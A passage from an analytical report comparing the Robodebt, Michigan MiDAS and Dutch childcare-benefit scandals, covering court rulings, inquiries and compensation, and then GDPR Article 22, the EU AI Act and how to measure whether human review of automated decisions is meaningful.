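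Its reasoning had two parts, the first about entitlement. Childcare law linked the benefit to the costs a parent could prove, and the Council concluded that a parent who could not show she had paid the full amount had no right to any benefit for that period. The mother in the earlier example, who could prove €11,700 of her €12,000 in costs, was therefore entitled to nothing.

The second part was about repayment. Under the general law on income-related benefits, a person owed the amount to be recovered "in its entirety", which the Council read as requiring Toeslagen to demand all of it. Dutch administrative law normally requires officials to avoid decisions with consequences out of proportion to the decision's purpose, but the Council held that this rule did not help parents because the statute left Toeslagen no choice.

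A parent could therefore lose an appeal even with a patient judge, a complete file and a sympathetic story. Some district judges were uneasy about the results, but the Council could overturn any judgment that departed from its established position. Toeslagen could also cite each new ruling as confirmation that it was applying the law correctly.

The Council changed course on 23 October 2019. It ruled that a parent who had paid part of her costs could keep a proportionate share of the benefit. It also ruled that Toeslagen did not always have to reclaim the full amount and should weigh the consequences for the parent. Under the new approach, the mother in the example would owe about €250 instead of €10,000.

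The legislature had not changed the relevant provisions, so the earlier rulings are hard to defend as the only possible reading of the law. The House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the administrative courts had for years helped sustain harsh enforcement that the law did not require.

The Council largely accepted this criticism in its own account, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), which concluded that the Council had kept to the strict line for too long. Consistency had been an important consideration, and judges have good reason to treat similar cases alike. But after several years of identical rulings, the concern for consistency also made it harder for them to admit that the first ones had been wrong.

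### The Dutch ombudsman and CAF 11

In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, reached a much better result than his Australian counterpart. In *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, published that August, he criticised Toeslagen for stopping the CAF 11 families' benefits before examining their cases and then taking far too long to deal with their objections. He recommended an apology and compensation.

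But an ombudsman cannot enforce a recommendation, and his report covered only one investigation. The government promised better procedures but did not compensate the parents then. It could treat CAF 11 as an isolated failure while Toeslagen kept applying the "all or nothing" rule elsewhere, with the Council's approval.

In March 2017 the Council had already ruled in favour of a parent in the CAF 11 investigation whose payments Toeslagen had stopped. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at Toeslagen, wrote a memo that month recommending compensation for the parents in the investigation. Like DHS after Carney's ruling, her managers had a decision about one person and a lawyer's view of what it meant for others, but they did not act on that view.

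The parents made more progress when someone could compare their files. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency at the centre of CAF 11, represented many of them and saw that family after family was treated the same way. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then pursued the matter for years. By the time the Council changed its mind in October 2019, the scandal was a national political issue.

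### Why individual appeals missed the pattern

The table compares how far individual challenges got in each place with what eventually changed the practice.

| Place | Result of individual challenges | Why the practice continued | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The tribunal often set averaged debts aside | Unpublished rulings; DHS neither appealed nor changed the rule | A Federal Court case that the government could not easily end by cancelling the debt |
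| Michigan | Judges rarely upheld fraud findings | Few people appealed; each ruling covered one claimant | A federal lawsuit, pressure from the Department of Labor and public criticism |
| Netherlands | Parents generally lost under the "all or nothing" rule | The Council of State upheld it | Press and parliamentary pressure, then the Council's reversal |

Appeals reach only a small and unrepresentative share of an agency's decisions. Kyrou's 545 first-tier rulings on averaging amount to about one for every 700 of the at least 390,116 Robodebt debts. The people most exposed to default decisions, such as those who had moved house, were the least likely to appeal in time.

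Many successful appeals did not test the rule either. Suppose DHS raises 1,000 false debts by averaging. Nine hundred recipients never challenge their debts, and 90 clear theirs with payslips. The other 10 have no payslips and go to the tribunal, where eight win because averaging is not evidence. DHS has corrected 98 debts, but for 90 of them it can say that the recipient simply supplied new information. Only the eight tribunal decisions show that the method is at fault. Different members hear these cases in private, so perhaps nobody outside DHS sees more than one or two of the decisions.

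The agency also gains far more from a narrow correction than the individual loses. Masterton wanted to be rid of a debt of less than $4,000, and DHS could drop it without conceding anything about the other debts. A person who wins this way has little reason to continue the case, and may have no legal right to.

Publishing the rulings would have helped in Australia, because recipients and tribunal members could have cited them. But the Dutch rulings were public, and the lower courts spread the Council's mistake by following them. Publication also does not force an agency to accept a ruling. In October 2024, more than a year after the royal commission reported, DSS announced that it would review another group of old income-related debts using its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal decision that August had cast doubt on its method.

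## What the inquiries found and who was held responsible

Someone with access to an agency's internal papers could see what was not visible in separate appeals. Australia appointed a royal commission and then investigated individual officials. The Dutch parliament held two inquiries, and the data protection authority also investigated. Michigan relied mainly on its Auditor General and the UIA's review of its own decisions.

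### The Australian royal commission

The government set up the royal commission in August 2022 to find out who had created Robodebt and why, how officials had handled warnings and complaints, and what harm the scheme had done. Commissioner Catherine Holmes could compel evidence. She heard 115 witnesses, and the government produced more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times.

Holmes concluded that the decision to remove human intervention "was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. One reason was that the system was very poor at recognising people who could not cope with a debt notice. A web form would not detect that someone was ill or desperate, as an officer on the phone might. The Attorney-General's Department, which summarised the report for other agencies, cites the commission's remark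 that "empathy could not be programmed into the Scheme".

DHS marked some people as vulnerable in their files, but it decided that the markers for released prisoners and people with heavy caring duties were irrelevant to compliance reviews. At times it also ignored markers that had expired. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

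The commission's evidence gives less support to the idea that removing staff caused the false debts. The use of averaging rose dramatically in the manual version of 2015, when officers still handled every file. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before any debt could be calculated by averaging. DHS still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts over the next three financial years, so the manual step did not make averaging a last resort again.

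The 2017 redesign seems to have cleared more people. About 48 per cent of those who received a first letter under it ended up with no debt, compared with about 20 per cent under the OCI. But the two groups may have differed, and DHS had improved its letters and accepted bank statements more readily as well as adding staff, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the manual step.

The commission also found that in 2014, before the scheme began, DHS had compared debts calculated by averaging with those its officers calculated manually. Just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed. Even a difference of a few dollars would count, so this does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing. But when DHS told the Ombudsman in 2017 that it had not modelled such errors, it already had evidence that averaging usually gave the wrong amount.

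Holmes did not blame front-line staff. She found that DHS had failed to consult them when it designed the scheme. Some told her they felt ill-prepared to help distressed callers and at risk of making wrong decisions, though she cautioned that their evidence might not represent everyone's experience.

The commission's harshest findings concerned senior officials. Staff had drafted a brief on the 2015 pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, but Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, decided not to send it to her. The commission thought that either Campbell had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to give her bad news. It also concluded that she knew the March 2015 Cabinet proposal was misleading, because it did not mention averaging, and that she chose to stay silent. Campbell called this an oversight.

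Several ministers came in for criticism too:

- Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had signed a document saying that the scheme needed new legislation. He then took a proposal to Cabinet that said it did not, without asking what had changed.
- Alan Tudge, as human services minister, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.
- Michael Keenan, who succeeded Tudge in that role, did not make sure that the scheme was lawful.
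- Stuart Robert, the last minister in charge of it, publicly defended the debts with statistics that he knew could not be right.

Robert said ministers had a duty to defend government programmes. Holmes accepted that Cabinet solidarity required him to support the policy, but it did not require him to make false statements of fact. She cleared Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, because Payne was entitled to trust the proposal's assurance that income would be assessed as before.

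The commission also calculated that the scheme had made a net loss of $565 million. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, but it saved an estimated $406 million and spent about $971 million running the scheme and winding it back.

### The public service conduct inquiries

The commission had no power to punish anyone, so Holmes used a sealed chapter to refer some people to other bodies. One was the Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the public service's code of conduct. Its *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* describes how two independent reviewers examined 16 current and former officials. Holmes had referred only current employees, who could still be penalised. Agency heads and a minister added the others. Some former department heads argued that the law did not cover them, and parliament amended it in August 2024 to settle the point.

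The reviewers found that 12 of the 16 had broken the code, 97 times in all. Campbell had breached it 12 times and Renée Leon, her successor at DHS, 13 times, according to SBS. Both had left the public service by then, so neither could be demoted or fined.

The number of breaches is a poor guide to blame. Leon inherited the scheme, which DHS had designed and launched under Campbell. The royal commission found that Leon misled the Ombudsman in 2019 by telling him that the scheme's legal position was not uncertain, and that she took weeks to pass on the Solicitor-General's advice that it was unlawful. But it did not suggest that she ever acted in bad faith. Leon publicly objected to the reviewers' findings, saying that she had worked to stop Robodebt and lost her job soon after it ended, though her delay in passing on the advice weakens her claim that she worked to stop it.

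The reviewers concluded that no single person was accountable for the whole of Robodebt. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports that they described a chain of individual failures under intimidating senior leaders. Some managers had delegated unsustainable amounts of work to junior staff, then used that workload to explain why DHS had overlooked the scheme's legal and ethical risks. Work pressure thus affected the people who were supposed to check the scheme, as well as the compliance officers who worked under daily targets.

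### The 2026 anti-corruption report

Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Morrison, Campbell, Withnell, and three other senior officials, Serena Wilson, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. In 2024 the commission decided not to investigate any of them. After complaints, the official who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a declared conflict of interest over one of the six. An outside delegate, the former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner who had no part in the first decision.

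Its remit was much narrower than Holmes's. The investigators had to decide whether the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct during particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. They questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private hearings and published their report in March 2026.

They found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging, when he knew that automatic averaging would be central to it. DSS's lawyers had already warned that averaging might not comply with the law, so his assurance removed the main obstacle to the proposal.

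The other was Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, who had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman in 2017. She had dropped her objections to the scheme in 2015 because DHS assured her that it would not use averaging. When she discovered that DHS was using it, she supported DHS's claim that the scheme was lawful and did not tell the Ombudsman what had happened. The royal commission had described how DSS gave the Ombudsman's office two conflicting legal opinions and explained the conflict by falsely claiming that DHS had changed the process to address the concerns in the first.

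Withnell and Wilson had both already retired, and neither will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The commission had compelled them to answer questions, so a criminal court could not admit some of their most important statements. Without those statements, the commission did not think the evidence could prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The investigators cleared the other four of corruption, though they agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme. In Campbell's case, Holmes had inferred that she stopped PricewaterhouseCoopers from delivering its critical report. The investigators asked the firm for any record of such an instruction, and it produced eight documents, none of which contained one. This shows how much the allegation depended on inference, though it does not prove that Campbell never gave the instruction.

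The two bodies disagreed most clearly about Morrison. Holmes thought he should have asked why the proposal no longer needed legislation. The anti-corruption investigators replied that officials would probably have told him DSS now understood the scheme better, and that he could reasonably have accepted this. They also accepted his evidence that he had relied on the finance department's summary. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and the Cabinet committee that considered them met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks.

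That is a reasonable defence against an accusation of dishonesty. It also suggests that Cabinet's approval of Robodebt was close to nominal review. The ministers had the authority to reject the scheme, but their papers did not mention averaging, and the ministers had little time to check what the papers said. The defence is weaker for Morrison, who had more information than his colleagues because he had signed the earlier document about the need for legislation.

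### Refunds and settlements in Australia

In May 2020 the government announced it would refund repayments on any debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It paid back $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly $1,960 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It did not first work out what each person really owed, so these figures do not show how many debts were false.

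The class action's first settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, added $112 million in compensation from the government. Legal costs took $10.3 million of this, leaving $101.7 million for the recipients. Services Australia (2022) explained that people would receive more if they had repaid more and had been without the money for longer. The payments therefore worked much like interest and were not based on the distress that a false debt had caused.

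When the judge approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission later uncovered much more about what they had known. In September 2024 the recipients' lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed against the settlement. A year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, more than four times the first amount.

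The full agreement was worth up to $548.5 million, including up to $13.5 million for legal costs and $60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) put the programme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

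About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the compensation. Omni Bridgeway, which funded the case, wanted 15 per cent of it, or $71.25 million. That would leave registrants with about $3,200 each on average, compared with $3,800 if the funder received nothing. Omni Bridgeway took a dispute over its payout to the appeals court in August (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

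Most people are still waiting for their money, or have only just received it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, says that people who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment of their losses must wait until at least mid-2028. A recipient sent a false debt notice in late 2016 could therefore wait nearly 12 years for full compensation.

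In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to protect the payments from some government deductions, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a bill tracker. The compensation will not count as income for recipients on benefits. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services promised a separate income tax exemption by the middle of 2027.

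Like Robodebt, the second settlement relied on people responding to a notice. To qualify, they had to respond to one sent by post, email, text message or myGov, and register by May 2026 at the latest. Anyone who had moved house or stopped checking myGov could miss out on compensation, just as they had missed the original letter. Courts need some way to identify claimants, but the government had used its own records to refund people in 2020.

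### Michigan's audits and the agency's own review

Michigan held no inquiry comparable with the royal commission. The state's Auditor General published two audits of the UIA in 2016, one of MiDAS and one of the agency's services to claimants. The audits were meant to assess how well the system and services worked, not to establish who had decided to let a computer make fraud findings or whether anyone had ignored warnings.

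The MiDAS audit, released in February, covered security, access to data and the handling of appeals. The auditors found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals and demanded the money back. They also reported that judges had affirmed 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings and only 21 per cent of the agency's decisions in other disputes, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed*, so the agency was doing badly even where it had not alleged fraud.

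The other 92 per cent of fraud cases included some that judges had modified or sent back to the agency, so not all of those claimants had won outright. FOX 17 therefore went too far in describing them as "presumed innocent". Deb Fragel, an advocate who represented claimants, complained that they took time off work and travelled to a hearing, only to learn on arrival that their case had been dismissed.

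The UIA broadly accepted the audit. It said it was training staff and pointed out that the MiDAS servers had not suffered a breach or loss of data. That was a fair answer to the security findings, but it did not help people whose fraud findings were still in force.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's review of fraud findings, completed in August 2017, did much more for claimants. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, or about $470 for each of the 43,928 reversals. The refunds are far smaller than the false claims against people because many had never paid what the agency demanded.

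The review did not address who was responsible. Governor Rick Snyder had appointed new leaders, and Sharon Moffet-Massey, who had defended automated decisions as legal, lost her position as director in early 2017. Her replacement, Michelle Beebe, said she wanted to fix problems, "not to place blame or take credit". Her approach may have made employees more willing to admit mistakes, but it also meant the agency never publicly explained who had approved the fraud rules or why staff had kept applying them.

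The lawsuits filled some of this gap by bringing out testimony about the rejected warnings. *Bauserman*, the class action over seized tax refunds and wages, ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022. This was in addition to the refunds and roughly doubled what the state had agreed to pay. People who lost a home or went bankrupt because of a false finding could have lost far more than their share of either amount.

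### The Dutch parliamentary inquiries

In 2020 a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives investigated what ministers had known and done about the treatment of parents. Ministers, former ministers and officials gave evidence under oath over two weeks in November. The committee reported in December that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

The committee blamed Toeslagen for treating parents as groups of suspects, ministers for pushing for tougher enforcement and responding slowly to the harm, and parliament for passing a law that left little room for individual circumstances. It also blamed the administrative courts for upholding a harsh reading of that law, and criticised the government for giving parliament and journalists incomplete or late information.

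Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for Toeslagen, resigned in December 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister during the worst years, stepped down as Labour leader on 14 January 2021, and the whole cabinet resigned the next day, acknowledging collective responsibility. An election was already due that March. Mark Rutte, who had led the government throughout the period, returned as prime minister of a new government in January 2022 after his party won the election.

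Nobody faced trial. In 2020 the finance ministry asked prosecutors to consider whether the tax authority had discriminated or unlawfully demanded money. The prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law largely protects state bodies from prosecution for carrying out public duties, and partly because they saw no grounds to suspect individual officials.

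Parliament later set up a full inquiry into fraud policy and public services, which published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. The inquiry looked beyond childcare benefit at how successive governments had come to treat people on benefits as potential fraudsters. It again held ministers, legislators and judges jointly responsible, and warned that something similar could happen again.

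Officials were already checking every application that the risk classification model selected, so the inquiry could not have addressed that warning by calling for human review.

### The data protection findings and fines

The Dutch data protection authority concentrated on how the tax authority had used personal data, so it could identify specific breaches of the law. In 2020 it found that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways: it had kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities when it no longer needed them, used nationality in the risk classification model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. In May 2018 Toeslagen's records still listed about 1.4 million people as having a second nationality.

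The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for these breaches in December 2021. In April 2022 it imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the FSV, a register of suspected fraudsters that had held information on more than 270,000 people, often without good reason.

The two fines totalled €6.45 million, enough to give 215 families the basic compensation of €30,000. They had little financial effect because one part of the state was paying another. The findings were more useful. Someone whose application was correct could still have suffered discrimination in being selected for checking, and an official who then checked the application fairly could not undo that. Of all the bodies that examined the three schemes, the data protection authority showed most precisely what was wrong with a selection system.

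### Compensation in the Netherlands

An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found that Toeslagen had been biased against parents in CAF cases. In early 2020, the government then set aside about €500 million to compensate families. That December it promised at least €30,000 to every parent who qualified, even if they had lost much less. It later cancelled many of their debts and added payments for their children.

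About 70,000 people applied, and around 44,000 have received compensation. At €30,000 each, the basic payments alone would cost €1.32 billion. The expected cost of the whole operation has grown to many billions of euros, because parents can claim further losses and the state has to employ many people to assess those claims.

Toeslagen deliberately dropped its old habit of demanding every document and used a brief initial check to get the first €30,000 to parents quickly. This made it more likely that people who were not victims would be paid. NRC's sources claimed there were at least 20,000 such recipients. If they were right, at least €600 million in basic payments went to the wrong people.

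Parents who had lost more than €30,000 faced a much slower process. Officials had to reconstruct years of files, and parents then had to show how a reclaimed benefit had led to other losses, such as a job or a home. Toeslagen often missed its legal deadlines, and courts ordered it to make decisions. The work is still unfinished almost seven years after the government first set money aside.

Progress has been slow partly because the compensation was generous. A parent who lost €2,000 could receive €30,000 after a short check, while severely harmed parents had to wait behind thousands of other claimants for a full assessment. A smaller fixed payment with faster help for the worst cases might have been fairer, but by late 2020 the government was under intense pressure to pay every parent before Christmas or soon after.

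In December 2024 a new junior minister, Sandra Palmen, took over responsibility for the compensation. She was the Toeslagen lawyer who had recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents in 2017.

### Who got the blame

The inquiries had different powers and answered different questions, so an official whom one of them left out was not necessarily blameless.

| | Australia | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
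| Software | The decision to automate was a key factor in the harm | Auditors found faults in MiDAS | The data protection authority found unlawful use of nationality |
| Front-line officers | Not blamed; managers had ignored their warnings | No public findings about individuals | Criticism fell on the organisation |
| Senior officials | The most severe findings, including two of corruption | New leaders, but no inquiry into the old ones | Criticised for the treatment of parents |
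| Ministers | Several criticised; Morrison cleared of corruption | Not examined | Held collectively responsible |
| Legislators | Politicians criticised for hostility to people on benefits | Not examined | Blamed for a harsh law |
| Courts and tribunals | The tribunal had not stopped the scheme | Appeal results used as evidence against the agency | Blamed for upholding the harsh rule |

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT, objected to blaming the technology for Robodebt and argued that the failure lay in people's judgment about what it could do. Holmes would probably not have disagreed, since she criticised officials' decision to remove staff.

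The inquiries' leniency towards front-line officers seems right for the Australian staff who followed instructions to average incomes, but is less convincing for some others. Nobody, as far as the evidence shows, had ordered the officer in Ms H's case to overlook the older letter in her file, and Dutch CAF staff had considerable freedom in deciding which parents to suspect. Still, punishing individual officers would have done little to change the rules under which thousands of colleagues were making similar decisions.

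The Dutch findings about legislators and judges are unusual and open to objection. Members of parliament were judging their own institution, and many parties had demanded tougher action against fraud. The 2020 committee also criticised the courts without calling any judges to its public hearings. Dutch judges could fairly complain about that, although the Council of State's own review largely confirmed the criticism a year later.

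Sharing blame so widely can also make it easier for each person to escape it, because if ministers, officials, parliament and the courts all failed, each can blame the other three. The Australian approach identified particular people and what they had done, but it took until 2026 to produce two findings of corruption, and neither led to a prosecution.

The difference also reflects the law in each country. Australian legislation already required DHS to use fortnightly income, so Holmes could concentrate on the officials and ministers who had disregarded it. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court had ruled for years that the law required full recovery, so an inquiry that looked only for officials who broke the rules would have missed much of the harm.

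## What has been required of human review since

European law already restricted fully automated decisions when Toeslagen began using its risk classification model, and the EU has since added rules for artificial intelligence. Australia's government agreed to consider a law on automated decisions after the royal commission reported, but it has not yet passed one. Most of these rules require a person to take part in the decision. Whether that would have helped the people accused in the three schemes depends on what the reviewer could see and change.

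### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.

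A 1995 directive contained a similar rule, so Dutch parents had some protection throughout the scandal. The rule helped them little because officials decided their cases.

The word "solely" also lets agencies avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output. To prevent this, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidance that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

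Michigan and Australia are outside the EU, but if Article 22 had applied there, it would have covered MiDAS's auto-adjudicated findings and the debts that the OCI raised when nobody replied. It probably would not have covered the interim process of 2015-16, in which Australian officers averaged people's incomes by hand, even though the resulting debts were just as unreliable.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some scores that a person uses to make a decision. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay debts. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy against SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a score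 it had not calculated.

The same reasoning would fit many of Michigan's staff-assisted cases, where an examiner adopted a result MiDAS had already produced. It fits the Dutch model less well, because officials lowered benefits based on the parent's documents without knowing the application's score, and so did not draw strongly on it. Toeslagen did rely on the score to select applications, and selection could delay a payment for months. A parent could argue that this delay was serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but the SCHUFA ruling did not settle that point.

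### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more detailed requirements. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

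High-risk uses include deciding whether people qualify for public benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The developer of a system that does only preparatory work is sometimes exempt from these duties, but not if the system profiles people. Toeslagen therefore could not have avoided the duties by pointing out that its model only selected files.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these.

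Article 14 would have stopped Toeslagen from hiding the reasons for a selection from the officials who checked it. An official who saw that a parent's nationality had raised her score could have objected. Other parts of the Act address this fault more directly by requiring developers to examine training data for bias and public bodies to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it.

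The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, because it defines AI systems by their ability to infer outputs from data and excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Yet Robodebt's simple rule of dividing a year's pay by 26 led to far more false accusations than the Dutch model did.

### Australia's unfinished legislation

Two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework. This would give people a clear way to seek review, require departments to explain their automation in plain language, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. The commission also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions.

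If DHS had published its averaging rule in 2016, any social security lawyer could have compared it with the Act. Instead, the rule came before tribunal members in private hearings, one debt at a time. Publication would have made the legal problem much harder to contain, though it would not have forced DHS to stop.

One of the commission's less prominent recommendations was that Services Australia stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. That would have spared Ms H a debt collector's demand for money she did not owe. Another was to improve the ways front-line staff can give feedback. Colleen Taylor had already tried several channels, so a new one would have helped only if someone had to act on what she reported.

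The government agreed to consider the framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) opened a public consultation that ran until January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. In July 2026, three years after the commission reported, ministers were still promising to "develop a framework" (Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*).

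Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as openness about where agencies use automation, a person with the power to override high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill would cover systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would also generally bar agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. OPAX records no vote on the bill, and bills from independent members rarely pass without the government's support.

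Two narrower rules do exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. This requirement would not have stopped Robodebt, because social security law already allowed the head of the department to use computer programs to make decisions. The Act did not allow debts based on averaging alone, whether a computer or an officer did the arithmetic.

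From 10 December 2026, organisations must also disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). People who never saw their Robodebt letter would have been unlikely to look for a privacy policy.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2025) has made a proposal that comes closer to addressing the central fault. It argues that automated systems should not reverse the burden of proof and that individuals should not bear most of the harm from the systems' errors. Under such a rule, DHS could still have written to people about discrepancies, but it would have had to obtain pay records before raising debts against those who did not answer.

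### Measuring whether a review is meaningful

A law can require an agency to use competent reviewers, but outsiders also need a way to tell whether the reviews are any good. The four conditions of meaningful review suggest measures that an agency could publish.

| Condition | What to measure | Failure it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the officer sees the reason for the flag; share of adverse decisions with evidence beyond the flag itself | Robodebt debts that rested only on an annual total |
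| Time | Minutes spent on each case, shown separately for simple and difficult cases | Daily targets that discouraged officers from waiting for bank statements |
| Authority | Override rate, with reasons, and whether the overrides took effect; power to stop a batch | Michigan examiners who had to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered |
| Instruction | What officers' orders and performance targets reward; blind re-examination of a sample | Orders to ignore evidence that a recipient owed nothing |

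Average review times can mislead. An officer who spends 2 minutes on each of nine cases and 282 minutes on the tenth averages 30 minutes per case, the same as an officer who spends 30 minutes on every case. The agency should therefore report how many decisions took only a minute or two.

The override rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose two agencies each flag 1,000 people, and officers at each overturn 20 of the flags.

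| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong flags overturned | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags upheld | 0 of 980 | 380 of 980 |

An agency can't show that its human review works by reporting that trained staff agreed with the computer 98 per cent of the time. It could report the same figure if its system were accurate and its officers caught every mistake, or if its system were terrible and its officers approved almost everything.

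A high override rate proves little either. If Agency B's officers overturned 200 flags at random, they would correct about 80 wrong ones and cancel about 120 right ones. About 320 of the 800 flags they upheld would be wrong, still an error rate of 40 per cent.

Blind re-examination can distinguish the two agencies. A second officer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first officer's decision. In a sample of 200 upheld cases, the second officer would expect to find no errors at Agency A and about 78 at Agency B. The sample should also include cases that officers cleared, since some of those may be real overpayments.

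An agency can also slip cases with known answers into the ordinary workload, much as airports add images of fictional weapons to baggage scans. If officers approve 45 of 50 debts that managers know to be false, their review offers little protection.

Re-examination works only if the second officer has better evidence than the first. An officer who rechecked Robodebt debts against the same annual totals would have confirmed most of them, and one who rechecked Michigan's findings under the quarterly averaging policy would have repeated the original mistakes. Both would have needed the employer's weekly or fortnightly records. The second officer also applies the rule as given, so an agency needs a lawyer to test rules such as the Dutch "all or nothing" one.

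When a rule is wrong, correcting one file at a time is too slow. A reviewer who finds that the system has counted one employer as two should be able to hold every case with the same error until the fault is fixed, without needing approval from a manager who has a savings target. Taylor could have used this power in early 2016, before DHS raised most of the Robodebt debts.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that requirements for human oversight can do what governments rely on them to do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some call for officials to keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

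Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. In the studies he reviews, people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they override good advice as well as bad. Oversight policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, who may have had little control.

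He would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead.

Robodebt's history supports Green in one important respect. DHS added a manual step in 2017 that made the scheme look more careful, but most debts still relied on averaging.

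But the redesign also cleared a larger share of people, and Michigan reversed a smaller share of the findings that involved staff. Both comparisons are imperfect, but they make it risky to conclude that human review is worthless. Officers who could obtain evidence corrected mistakes, including those in the debts of Ms D and Ms G. Many of the experiments Green relies on measure how well people judge an algorithm's prediction, which is harder than comparing an average with a payslip.

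Other researchers have replied by asking more precisely what the human is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a person may be there to correct errors, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility, and urges lawmakers to specify the role. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, understands it well enough, and has self-control and suitable intentions. Green could accept much of this, since he also wants agencies to prove that their oversight works.

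The Australian case shows a weakness in his own remedy. Cabinet approved Robodebt from papers that did not mention averaging, and an approval process that relied on the same papers would have failed in the same way. Approval would have to depend on evidence that outsiders could check, such as DHS's 2014 comparison of averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Officers would still have to review cases afterwards, because no advance test would have revealed that the letter proving Ms H's case was in an old file.

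### The return of Australia's job-seeker penalties

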